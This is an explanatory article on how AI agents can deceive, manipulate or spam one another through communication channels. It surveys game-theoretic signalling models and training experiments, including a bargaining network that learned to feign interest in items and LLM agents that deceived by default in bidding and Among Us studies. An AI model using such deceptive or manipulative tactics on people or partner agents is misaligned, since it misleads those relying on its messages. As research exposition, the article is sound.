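# Deception, spam and manipulation through communication channels between AI agents

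## How AI agents exchange messages and how messages can mislead

AI agents are programs that observe their surroundings, act, and pursue a goal. An agent may be a small neural network that steers a character through a simulated maze, or a large language model (a network trained to produce text) with tools for searching the web, running code and placing orders. Agents exchange messages because each has information that the others lack. For example, one robot may have just driven down a corridor that another is about to enter, or a hotel's booking agent may have the room prices while a traveller's agent has the budget. A receiver usually has to act before it can check a message, and sometimes it can never check, so a sender can mislead it or bury useful messages under useless ones.

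Much of the older research, from the second half of the 2010s, trained pairs or small groups of networks to invent a code from nothing. Newer work studies language models that write to each other in ordinary language, in experiments and in commercial use.

### Three kinds of channel

In a discrete channel, the sender picks a symbol, or a string of symbols, from a fixed list. The symbols start out meaningless. The networks begin with random parameters and no vocabulary, and they develop a code by interacting, which is why researchers call it emergent communication (*Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, 2024). In *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) describe agents whose word for pizza was "5261 2250 5211", where 5261 stood for food and 2250 for baked food. An observer has to work out what such a message means before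 checking whether it is true.

In a continuous channel, the sender transmits a vector, which is a list of real numbers. Foerster and colleagues built an influential early example, DIAL, in 2016. During training, the error in the receiver's behaviour flows back through the vector and adjusts the sender directly. This helps teams coordinate more reliably than discrete symbols do, but Lazaridou and Baroni point out that it turns the two agents into one large network, each with access to the other's internal states. It is therefore a poor model of parties who might deceive each other, since a sender with its own interests would have little reason to let the receiver's errors rewrite its messages. Discrete symbols block this flow, so each agent treats the other as part of its environment and learns only from reward.

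The third channel is natural-language text. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that combine a language model with modules for perception, memory, planning, tools and action. In its running example, a user asks for a trip to Beijing, and the user's agent splits the job into sights, weather, tickets and hotel and assigns the parts to other agents across the internet. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (November 2024) connects agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent-to-Agent Protocol (April 2025) connects agents to one another, including agents from different companies. These protocols give messages a shared format but don't ensure that they are true, so a hotel agent could still falsely claim to have only one room left. Because the words already have established meanings, an observer can identify such a claim as false from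 the first message, whereas messages in an invented code would first require a good deal of analysis.

### How reward shapes a message

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to what it does or says. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and training adjusts the network to make rewarded behaviour more frequent. Lazaridou and Baroni illustrate this with a referential game. The sender sees two photographs, say a dog and a car, with the car marked as the target, and sends one symbol. The receiver sees the symbol and both photographs in random order, and points at one. Both agents get a reward if it points at the car. Over many rounds, they develop a working code without being told which symbol goes with which picture.

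A standard update rule for such training is REINFORCE. In its simplest form it changes the sender's weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid o)$$

where $o$ is what the sender observed, $m$ the message it sent, $\pi_\theta(m \mid o)$ the probability that its policy gave to that message, $R$ the reward that followed and $\alpha$ a step size. A positive reward makes the same message more likely the next time the sender observes something similar, and a negative one makes it less likely. Truth does not appear anywhere in the formula. In the referential game informative messages win because both agents profit when the receiver gets it right. Where a sender earns more when the receiver gets it wrong, the same rule strengthens the misleading message just as readily, and it takes only trial and error to get there.

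Language models learn most of their language by imitating human text, so they can also learn to manipulate from it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that this text contains plenty of manipulation, and that later optimisation for approval, clicks or watch time can reward more of it even if no designer intends this. The paper is about influence on people, but neither mechanism depends on the reader being human.

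### Lies, deception, manipulation and spam

Suppose two delivery robots, A and B, work in one warehouse and share a digital map. Each can mark a corridor as open or blocked and attach notes. Each earns credit for its own parcels, and they compete for a single charging dock.

An agent lies when it sends a message whose established meaning is false and has the information to know it is false. For example, a robot lies if it drives through the north corridor, finds it clear, and marks it blocked. Philosophers usually require more. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it is false, and intends that person to believe it. Read strictly, this definition rules out lying to a robot, because the speaker must believe the addressee is a person. It also counts someone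 as a liar if they believe their statement is false but it turns out to be true. The narrower definition for machines leaves out beliefs and intentions and uses only what the sender had observed and what it then sent, which an experimenter can check in the logs.

A false message can also be an honest error. If glare on the floor makes A's camera register a wall and A marks the corridor blocked, B loses just as much time, but nothing in A's data indicated that the corridor was clear.

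The word "established" in the definition matters most for invented codes. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues that deception depends on the receiver expecting a signal to be used in a certain way, and that repeated exploitation weakens this expectation. If A marks every open corridor as blocked, B will eventually learn to ignore the mark or read it as "open", and the mark will no longer mislead. Deception can still persist if it is occasional and the signal is mostly used honestly, or if the sender has a lasting advantage in knowledge.

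Now suppose that a fallen pallet really does block the far end of the north corridor, and A posts "north corridor blocked at far end". The message is true, and according to A's own data, B's turn-off lies well before the pallet. But B's planner avoids any corridor with a warning on it, so B takes the long way round and A gets the dock. Philosophers call such a true but misleading statement a palter. A has deceived B without lying, because it has caused B to act as if B held a false belief, to A's advantage.

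Whether deception requires an intention to deceive is disputed. Brian Skyrms, quoted in *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020), follows biologists in counting misinformation as deception if it is sent systematically and benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. A single camera error that happens to benefit the sender therefore doesn't count. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) and *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also adopt functional definitions of this kind. The latter requires that the receiver's action brings the sender an actual or potential gain, that the action is reasonable given what the receiver believes, and that this belief doesn't match the sender's own. There is less agreement about whether silence can be deception. Searcy and Nowicki, the biologists on whom *Alignment of Language Agents* draws, exclude withholding a signal, whereas *Deception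 and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an experiment in which language-model agents play the social deduction game Among Us, counts concealment as deception, along with falsification and equivocation.

The objection to defining deception by its effects is that the definition is too broad. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a program that flips one coin to decide whether it announces insider trading and a second to decide whether it will admit to it. A quarter of its runs look deceitful, though nothing in the program selects the false report for its effect on anybody. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens doors. One could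 find out by varying what the owner believes and seeing whether the dog adjusts. The same test works on the robots. If A stops posting false marks about corridors that B has just inspected, its messages depend on what B knows, which is better evidence of a strategy than the false marks alone, however many there are. Shkolnikov ran similar tests on two families of open-weight language models, with mixed results. Some deceptive-looking behaviour arose without the supposed mechanism, but in other cases changing the recipient's information changed the model's preference for a deceptive answer.

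The functional definition is enough to judge whether a channel can be trusted, since B is late either way. It does not predict what A would do in a different warehouse.

Manipulation is the use of a channel in a way that benefits one party and leaves the other worse off than it would be with no communication. Suppose robots A and B each deliver 20 parcels a shift with the map switched off. If the map is on and A posts false marks, so that A delivers 23 parcels and B delivers 17, A has manipulated B. If A instead reports accurately on nine corridors and lies about the tenth, the totals might be 24 and 21. B has then been deceived but not manipulated, because it still delivers more than it would without the map. Carroll and colleagues treat manipulation of people as a matter of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They find harm hard to measure because people change anyway and nobody can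 observe the same person without the influence. The comparison is easy with artificial agents, at least in a laboratory, because the experimenter can run the same agents again with the channel off.

Spam is a large volume of messages that are of no use to the receiver. If A posts "corridor 4 still open" ten times a second, every post is true, but B's planner spends its time reading them, and a real warning about the loading ramp sits hundreds of messages down the queue. The sender doesn't have to gain anything from spam, since a badly set timer is enough to produce it. Training does not necessarily discourage it. Lazaridou and Baroni report that networks in a referential game gave their longest messages to their most frequent inputs, the reverse of human language, because long messages are easier to tell apart and the sender was not penalised for length. Those messages helped the receiver,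 so they were not spam, but they show that agents should not be expected to keep messages short when length has no penalty. For language-model agents, Kong and colleagues list denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic, as one of the risks of letting agents from different organisations work together.

### Shared, mixed and opposed interests

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sorts situations by how far the parties' payoffs move together. Under pure common interest, whatever raises one agent's payoff raises the others' too, and under pure conflict, one agent's gain is always another's loss. Most situations fall between these extremes and involve mixed motives. If two players have two options each, and games are distinguished only by how the players rank the outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain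 some common interest.

The robot example shows why conflicting interests give an agent a reason to misreport. Suppose A gains one parcel and B loses two when A falsely marks a route "blocked", and let A's reward be its own parcels plus $w$ times B's. The lie changes A's reward by $1 - 2w$. With fully shared reward ($w = 1$), A loses by lying. A gains by lying when $w < \tfrac{1}{2}$, and it gains three times as much when rewards are directly opposed ($w = -1$) as when it is indifferent to B ($w = 0$). Even at $w = 0$, the robots share some interests. A collision at a blind corner would harm both, so A still has good reason to announce honestly that it is coming through. The same channel can therefore carry reliable messages on one subject and unreliable ones on another.

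In a setting like this, Dafoe and colleagues ask whether agents with incentives to misrepresent can trust each other to be honest, and whether they can detect dishonesty. They also ask whether agents can protect a channel by limiting it to matters on which they agree, by norms of honesty, or by other institutions. Under pure conflict they see no use for communication, because any message one side wants heard is one the other would rather not hear. Between pure conflict and fully shared interests, much depends on whether messages are cheap talk, meaning that the sender loses nothing by sending them, they bind nobody, and they cannot be verified. Game theory has exact results on how much information such messages can carry.

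*Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of studies in which agents develop their own code, found that most give all the agents the same reward. A few mix individual and shared rewards, and the survey found only one with pure competition. So there is the least evidence from trained agents about competitive settings, where the incentive to mislead is strongest.

### How much a message tells

Researchers need a number for how closely messages track the facts or the sender's behaviour, and the usual one is mutual information. It measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose A announces "left" or "right" before each junction and then turns. It announces each direction half the time, turns each way half the time, and does as it announced in 90% of cases:

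| | A turns left | A turns right |
|---|---|---|
| A announces "left" | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| A announces "right" | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The mutual information between message $M$ and action $A$ compares each cell with the value it would have if the two were unrelated, here 0.25:

$$I(M;A) = \sum_{m,a} p(m,a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(m,a)}{p(m)\,p(a)} = 0.9\log_2 1.8 + 0.1\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.53$$

An error-free announcement would carry one bit, so a 10% error rate destroys almost half the information. LibreTexts' *Example- Symmetric Binary Channel* analyzes a noisy wire in the same way, by subtracting the information lost (here about 0.47 bits) from the information put in (here 1 bit) to find how much gets through.

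Mutual information measures how well A's messages predict its turns, not whether they are honest. If A did the opposite of what it announced 90% of the time, the figure would still be 0.53 bits. A robot that always announced the wrong direction would score a perfect 1, because anyone who had noticed the pattern could predict its turns. A high rate of agreement also does not show that messages are informative. A robot that announces "left" 95% of the time and independently turns left 95% of the time will match its own announcements in about 90% of cases, yet its messages carry no information about its turns. The mutual information between A's messages and A's turns also does not show whether B paid any attention, so signalling and listening need separate measures.

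### What different kinds of evidence can show

A game-theoretic proof can show which patterns of honest, vague or empty messages are stable for given payoffs and ideally rational players, but not that a learning network will find them. Training experiments can show this, and because the experimenter sets the rewards, they can also show that a change in interests caused a change in the messages. Lazaridou and Baroni stress that nearly all of these experiments test agents with the partners they trained with, so a result may reflect the habits of one pair. To learn whether a message had any effect, researchers have to replace or scramble it and watch the receiver, since a correlation between the message and the receiver's behavior may come from something both agents saw.

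In experiments with language models, lies are fairly easy to identify because the messages are readable and the experimenter knows what the sender knew. Motives are harder to identify because the prompt often supplies the role and the goal. Smith and colleagues think it unclear whether a model that plays a deceptive character is deceiving strategically or following instructions. Live networks of agents show unscripted behavior at scale. Their logs record who posted what and how often, which is much of what is needed to measure spam. But the logs seldom record what the sender had observed or how the receiver would have fared without the channel. Without those facts, an outsider can rarely tell a lie from an error or establish manipulation.

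## When game theory predicts honest, vague or empty messages

Game theorists work out what players would say and how they would react if each did as well as it could given the other's strategy. A pair of strategies that meets this condition is called an equilibrium. For cheap talk, the equilibria depend mostly on how closely the players' interests agree, so the simplest case is complete agreement.

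### Signals as conventions

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis asked how signals could get meaning when the players have no earlier language in which to agree on it. In his model, the sender sees a randomly chosen state and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one right act, and both players get a payoff of 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise. The referential game with the dog and the car is essentially a Lewis game played by networks.

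Suppose the states are rain and sun, equally likely, and the receiver must decide whether to bring an umbrella. If the sender sends A in rain and B in sun, and the receiver brings the umbrella only after A, they always succeed. They would succeed just as often with A and B swapped. Lewis called each of these arrangements a signalling system. Nothing in the game favours one over the other, so A means rain only by convention, because both players use it that way and neither has a reason to change alone.

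The same game has bad equilibria. If the sender sends A whatever the weather, the receiver learns nothing and may as well always bring the umbrella. If the receiver always brings it, the sender has no reason to vary its signal. Game theorists call this pooling, and here the players are right half the time. With three states, the players can also get stuck with a code that conveys only some of the information. *Propositional content in signals* (Skyrms and Barrett, 2019) describes a sender that uses signal 1 for both state 1 and state 2, and uses signals 2 and 3 interchangeably for state 3. If the states are equally likely, the pair succeeds two times in three, and neither player can fix the code alone. Players can therefore fail to communicate even when their interests don't conflict.

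Simple learners often escape the bad equilibria. In *Signals*, Skyrms (2008) describes players who learn by drawing balls from urns. The sender has an urn of signal balls for each state, and the receiver has an urn of act balls for each signal. After a success, each player adds another ball of the kind it drew. With two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, this process provably reaches a signalling system with probability one. The guarantee does not hold in every Lewis game. Skyrms and Barrett note that the more unequal the chances of the states, the more often simple reinforcement learners end up with a code that conveys only part of the information.

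### A sender with a bias

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of partly conflicting interests. In the warehouse, let $t$ be how congested the north corridor is, from 0 (empty) to 1 (jammed), with every value equally likely. Robot A knows $t$ and sends a message. Robot B then chooses a detour of length $a$. B does best when $a = t$, and its loss is $(a-t)^2$. A does best when B goes a little further out of the way, at $a = t + b$, so A's loss is $(a-t-b)^2$, where $b$ is A's bias.

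Exact honesty is not an equilibrium for any positive $b$. Suppose $b = 0.05$ and B believes whatever number A reports. When congestion is 0.30, A reports 0.35 and gets exactly the detour it wants. If B learns to subtract 0.05, A does better by adding 0.10, and so on.

Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the sender in effect divides the scale into intervals and reports only which interval $t$ lies in. Their theorem holds, but Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof.

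The lengths of the intervals follow from two conditions. Call the cuts $0 = t_0 < t_1 < \dots < t_N = 1$. If B knows only that $t$ lies between $t_{i-1}$ and $t_i$, its best detour is the midpoint. And if $t$ falls exactly on the cut $t_i$, A must be indifferent between the messages for the intervals on either side, because otherwise it would gain by using one of them slightly more often. A's preferred detour at that point, $t_i + b$, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

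$$t_i + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_{i-1}+t_i}{2} + \frac{t_i+t_{i+1}}{2}\right)$$

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

$$t_{i+1} - t_i = (t_i - t_{i-1}) + 4b$$

so each interval is $4b$ longer than the one before. If the first has length $\ell$, the $N$ lengths add up to $N\ell + 2N(N-1)b$, and this sum must equal 1. Since $\ell$ has to be positive,

$$2N(N-1)b < 1$$

For $b = 1/20$ the left side is 0.6 with three intervals and 1.2 with four, so three is the limit. The first interval has length $(1-0.6)/3 \approx 0.133$, and the others have lengths 0.333 and 0.533, which puts the cuts at about 0.133 and 0.467. Equilibria with one and two intervals exist as well:

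| Intervals | Cuts | B's detours | Information (bits) | B's average loss | A's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.5 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.067, 0.3, 0.733 | 1.40 | 0.016 | 0.018 |

In the best of these equilibria, A has three usable words, roughly "clear", "some traffic" and "busy". "Busy" covers more than half the scale, because A is always tempted to exaggerate in that direction. "Clear" is precise, because A rarely wants B to believe it when it is false. A larger bias leaves fewer words, and at $b = 1/4$ or more there is only one, which conveys nothing.

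None of these messages is a lie. A sends "busy" only when congestion is above 0.467, and B understands it that way. So the model predicts vague messages when the conflict of interest is mild. The vagueness hurts A too. Its average loss is 0.018 in the three-word equilibrium, but would be only 0.0025 if A could report exact values and have B believe them. B has reason to doubt exact reports, though, because if B believed them, A would gain by exaggerating.

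The one-interval equilibrium is called babbling. A's messages are unrelated to the congestion, and B ignores them and always takes a detour of 0.5. B has no reason to listen, so A has no reason to say anything informative. Babbling is an equilibrium for every value of $b$, including zero. Both players do better on average with more intervals, which is a reason to hope they reach an informative equilibrium, but the equilibrium conditions alone do not guarantee it.

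Sending or reading a message doesn't directly reduce any agent's payoff in this model. A babbler that posts once an hour is therefore equivalent to one that posts ten times a second, and studying spam requires adding a payoff penalty for reading.

### What a lie is when meaning depends on use

The players in an equilibrium understand each other's strategies, so what the receiver learns from a signal depends only on the situations in which the sender uses it. This makes lies hard to define. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a speaker who says "dog" while pointing at a dog four times out of five and at a tree the fifth time. A child could conclude that the speaker lies a fifth of the time, or that "dog" means "probably a dog, possibly a tree", in which case the speaker never lies.

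Skyrms's definition of deception, as systematic misinformation that benefits the sender at the receiver's expense, depends on what counts as misinformation. For Skyrms, a signal misinforms if it lowers the probability that the receiver gives to the true state or raises the probability of a false one. The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, test the definition on a game about an imaginary species. A female knows which of three equally common types she is and signals to a male, who chooses where to mate. Her payoff comes first in each cell:

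| | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial female | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious female | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic female | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females send the same signal and aquatic females send another. The male's best response to the shared signal is to go to the beach. When an amphibious female sends it, she gives him false information, because the signal raises the probability that she is terrestrial from 1/3 to 1/2. She gets 10 instead of the 2 she would get under full disclosure, and he gets 8 instead of 10, so she has deceived him by Skyrms's definition.

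Fallis and Lewis object that the male has only learned something true, that she is not aquatic. They compare this to a street performer hiding a ball under one of three cups. Turning over an empty cup raises the probability of each remaining cup from 1/3 to 1/2, including the wrong one, yet nobody would say the empty cup misled the player. They argue that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. They also object to measuring the sender's gain against full disclosure. In another of their games, a sender averages 8.3 with a partly misleading code, which is more than the 6 it would get by revealing everything but less than the 12 it would get by revealing nothing. The misleading signals could therefore be a mistake that learning would remove.

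Deception in their stricter sense can still be an equilibrium. Suppose seven out of nine terrestrial females signal "terrestrial" and the rest signal "amphibious", while amphibious females do the reverse. When an amphibious female signals "terrestrial", she lowers the probability that she is amphibious from 1/3 to 2/9, given what the male can observe. The male knows these proportions, but the beach is still his best choice after either signal, so he has no reason to change his response.

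The stricter view has the awkward consequence that a textbook case of animal deception stops counting as deception once the victims adapt. Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flash of *Photinus* females and eat the males that come. When the trick is new, the flash makes a male think a predator is less likely than it is. Once males have adapted, they correctly take the flash to mean that either a mate or a predator is there. Fallis and Lewis accept that the adapted males are not misled, and so not deceived.

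Whether a witness counts as a deceiver can also depend on how accuracy is measured. A comment under *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* describes a seeker whose object is equally likely to be north, south, east or west. Two thirds of witnesses are helpful and name the right direction, while one third are hostile and name the opposite one. If the object is north and a hostile witness says "south", the probability of north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, so the seeker is better informed by a measure that uses only the probability of the true state. But the probability of south rises to 2/3, and the seeker walks the wrong way. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors over all four directions, worsens from 0.75 to 0.89. Fallis and Lewis do not choose between such measures.

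Skyrms and Barrett avoid this problem by separating what a signal means from the information it carries. They take the meaning from situations in which sender and receiver want the same thing. "Wolf" means wolf because villagers and honest shepherds use it to coordinate, even if most of the alarms a boy raises are false. The *Photinus* flash means "receptive *Photinus* female", so a predator's imitation of it is false even if every male knows how likely a flash is to come from a predator. If sender and receiver never want the same thing, the account assigns the signal no meaning. Fallis and Lewis later moved in a similar direction in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, which offers a new account of content on which mimicry does mislead the receiver. Deception itself is still debated, and Martínez objects in *Deception as Cooperation* that functional definitions such as Skyrms's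 classify some perfectly cooperative uses of a channel as manipulative.

Skyrms and Barrett's proposal is the most usable of these for AI agents. English words already have meanings from cooperative human use. For an invented code, an experimenter can first let the agents communicate under a shared reward, record what each symbol comes to mean, and then give the sender a reason to misuse the symbols.

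Skyrms and Barrett simulated such a sequence, modelled on capuchin monkeys that give false predator alarms and grab the food when others flee. Urn learners first played a million rounds of a common-interest alarm game. The sender could then also give the alarm with no predator near, and on a quarter of all rounds it had a safe chance to profit from doing so. Over another million rounds it typically learned to lie on those occasions, with a success rate of about 0.90. In 97% of runs the receiver still chose correctly in just under three quarters of rounds, nearly the best it could do. It was deceived but not manipulated, because ignoring the alarm would have left it right only half the time. When safe chances to lie were much more common than a quarter, the lies eventually destroyed the alarm's meaning. When such chances were rare, the sender had trouble learning to recognise them.

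### When the sender can commit to a rule

The biased robot could not profit from honesty because it would always exaggerate once it saw the congestion. In what economists call Bayesian persuasion, the sender instead publicly fixes its reporting rule before it learns the state and can't depart from it afterwards. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, who introduced the model in 2011, illustrate it with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who convicts only if guilt is at least 50% likely. In their example, 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty.

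If the prosecutor could simply assert guilt, the judge would ignore the assertion and acquit everyone. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of those 60 defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. Nobody has lied, and the judge knows exactly how the investigation works and that 70% of defendants are innocent.

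The judge decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, the same number as by acquitting everyone, so the prosecutor gets the entire benefit of the information. But the judge is no worse off than with no communication. In any game with a single receiver that can freely ignore messages, the receiver does at least as well on average with the channel as without it, provided it understands the sender's rule. If it does worse, it must be misreading the messages.

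Groups lack this protection, so a sender can manipulate them with true statements that everyone understands. For example, three agents vote by majority on a joint plan that suits exactly one of them, and each is equally likely to be that one. If the plan passes, the agent it suits gains 1.5 and the others lose 1 each. With no information, each agent expects to lose 1/6 if the plan passes, so it votes no. A sender that wants the plan to pass commits to truthfully naming one agent that the plan does not suit, picked at random from the two. The other two agents then each have an even chance of being the one it suits, so each expects to gain 0.25 and votes yes. The plan passes every time, and over many votes each agent loses an average of 1/6 per vote.

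### Verification, message costs and reputation

Another remedy is to make messages checkable. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of verifiable information to Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. In their models a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose a seller's goods have quality 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally likely, and buyers pay what they expect the goods to be worth. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would expect 3, so sellers with 4 or 5 would show proof. Buyers would then expect an average of 2 from silent sellers, so the seller with 3 would show proof too. This continues until only the seller with the lowest quality has no reason to show proof, and buyers can infer that a silent seller has quality 1. The result holds only if proof is easy to provide and buyers are sure that the seller has it. If some sellers honestly have no evidence, sellers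 with unfavorable evidence can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

Costs can also discipline a sender, provided that false messages cost more than true ones. Suppose robot A reports a number $m$ and pays a penalty $k(m-t)^2$ for its distance from the truth. On a scale without an upper end, there is an equilibrium in which A always exaggerates by the same amount,

$$m - t = \frac{b}{k}$$

and B subtracts it. To see why, suppose B subtracts $c$ from every report. A then chooses $m$ to minimise $(m-c-t-b)^2 + k(m-t)^2$, and its best report equals $t + c$ only if $c = b/k$. Every report is literally false and B still learns the exact truth. With $b = 0.05$ and $k = 1$ the exaggeration is 0.05, and with $k = 0.1$ it is 0.5. On a scale that stops at 1 there is soon no room left for exaggerations of that size. This fits a result of Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap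 Talk*, who gave the sender both free messages and a second channel where misreporting is costly. As that cost shrinks, the model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk.

A flat fee per message costs liars and honest senders the same, so it does little to help receivers tell them apart. But a sender whose messages have no effect on receivers has no reason to pay it, so a fee could reduce spam even if it doesn't reduce lying.

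Reputation makes the sender pay later. Let a lie gain A an amount $g$ now, let B's trust be worth $h$ to A in every later round, and let A count each round $\delta$ times as much as the one before. If B discovers a lie with probability $q$ and then never trusts A again, A stays honest when

$$g < q\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,h$$

With $g = 1$, $h = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.9$, the right side is 1.8 if B catches every lie, so A stays honest. If B catches only half of them, the right side is 0.9 and A lies. The formula also requires that B can recognise A next time. An agent that can freely return under a new name loses little when caught.

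### Players that model each other's minds

Players in equilibrium understand each other completely. Schulz, Alon and their co-authors studied players with limited understanding in a 2023 workshop paper, *Emergent deception and skepticism via theory of mind*, and in its full journal version, *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*. "Theory of mind" here means a model of what another agent wants and believes. In their game, a buyer walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. A seller watches and then sets prices for a second purchase. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the distances to them and their prices.

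The simplest buyer ignores the seller and weighs value against distance. A seller that expects this can infer much about the buyer's preferences from its first choice. If the buyer walks eight steps for the apple, it must value the apple at about 8 or more, so the seller prices it just below 8. A more sophisticated buyer anticipates this inference. If it prefers the orange but the apple is close, it takes the apple so that the seller will think it dislikes oranges and price them low. This lowers the mutual information between the buyer's preferences and its first choice.

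A seller that expects this trick becomes sceptical. If the buyer chooses a very close apple, the seller ignores that choice and prices both fruits the same, but it still treats a long walk as strong evidence. A buyer one level higher, which models this sceptical seller, can do little to deceive it. Each agent only maximised its own reward, using a model of an opponent one level simpler than itself. Alon and colleagues did not program deception or suspicion into any of them.

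The buyer in this game signals through actions that reduce its own payoff, so the result does not transfer directly to cheap talk. The agents also plan for a single encounter and do not learn from repeated ones, and the computation grows exponentially with the depth of the modelling. In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, agents that model their opponents too deeply come to believe, falsely, that those opponents intend harm. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) proposes an alarm for agents that model too shallowly. The alarm compares observed behaviour with what the agent's model predicts, so the agent can notice that someone is deceiving it without understanding how.

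### Agents that are still learning

In a zero-sum game, where interests conflict completely, cheap talk is useless in equilibrium, because the sender gains by breaking any link between signals and states that the receiver could exploit. A sender that learns needs time to break the link, and Elliott Wagner's *Deterministic Chaos and the Evolution of Meaning* (2012) showed that this delay can last forever. In its zero-sum signalling game, payoffs resembled those of rock-paper-scissors, and strategies that earned more than average became more common. The mix of strategies among senders and receivers kept changing chaotically, and the signals kept carrying some information about the state, though never all of it.

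Wagner's result shows only that the equilibrium prediction can fail. In *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015) systematically varied the degree of common interest in an evolutionary model and found that it strongly predicted how much information passed between the players. Substantial communication with almost no common interest did occur, but rarely.

Learning can also produce deception that is absent at both the start and the end. Fallis and Lewis describe a sender with three states to report and only two signals. It starts by using one signal for state 1 and the other for states 2 and 3, which doesn't mislead the receiver. Because it benefits from doing so, the sender gradually switches to the first signal for state 2, until states 1 and 2 share that signal completely. This final code doesn't mislead the receiver either. During the switch, however, the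 receiver takes the first signal as strong evidence for state 1 and is misled whenever the state is 2. Whether an experimenter finds a deceptive agent can therefore depend on when training stops.

Equilibrium analysis also does not determine which equilibrium a learner will reach. In theory, a code works equally well if the meanings of "yes" and "no" are swapped, but a language model starts with English and is unlikely to use "yes" to mean no. The analysis compares a strategy with every possible alternative, whereas a neural network changes its weights in small steps and may never try the message that would have worked. If two networks send each other uninformative messages, their interests may therefore be opposed, or their training may have gone badly. The theory also takes the payoffs as given, which is reasonable for a network trained on a known reward but much less so for a language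 model whose goals nobody can write down.

Game theory's predictions about the direction of change carry over best to trained agents. In Crawford and Sobel's game, a larger bias should leave fewer usable messages, and researchers have trained networks on a version of the game to test this.

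## Training experiments with agents whose interests conflict

Two bargaining studies came before those tests, and their results seemed to conflict. In one, networks that had learned English from people began to use it to bluff. In the other, networks that had to invent a code did not learn to communicate at all when each earned only its own reward.

### Bargaining in English and in invented symbols

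In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained networks to divide a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls with a partner. Each side had its own private values for the items, totalling 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The network first learned to imitate 5,808 bargaining dialogues between people. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning, with a frozen copy of the imitator as its partner. They froze the copy because the language drifted away from English when both sides kept learning. In an added search step, the network drafted ten possible messages, simulated five continuations of each, and sent the one with the best average score.

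These changes made the network a much tougher bargainer. When the plain imitator played a copy of itself, the two scored about the same (5.4 and 5.5 points). With both changes, the network beat the imitator by 8.3 to 4.2. Against people it won by only 4.6 to 4.2, because many of them preferred no deal to giving in. 57% of its dialogues with people ended in agreement, compared with 77% for the imitator.

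The network also learned to feign interest. In one dialogue, there were four books, two hats and a ball, and only the hats had any value to the network, at 5 points each. It opened by offering the ball in return for the hats and books. When the person refused, it conceded the books and asked only for the hats. The person accepted, and the network got all 10 of its points while the person got 6. If the person took the first offer as a sign that the network wanted the books, this was deception, but it was not a lie, because neither offer was a false statement. It was also not manipulation, because the person got more than they would have without a deal.

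Lewis and colleagues found numerous such cases, though they did not count them, and they stress that nobody designed the tactic. The search step would favour any opening that led to high scores in simulation. The experiment did not test whether the network modelled its partner's beliefs, and a greedy first offer followed by a retreat looks the same either way. Current language models can bluff without such training. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language-model agents that competed in bidding deceived by default, and explicit permission to deceive made their messages more deceptive but did not win them more bids.

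*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) had two agents divide peppers, cherries and strawberries without using English, again with private values. On each turn, an agent proposed a split, and the other could accept it or make a counter-proposal. In some versions, the agents could see each other's proposals. In others, the proposals were hidden, although an accepted one still took effect, and the agents could send strings of up to six symbols from a vocabulary of 11. Unlike the symbols, which were cheap talk, a visible proposal bound its sender if the other agent accepted it.

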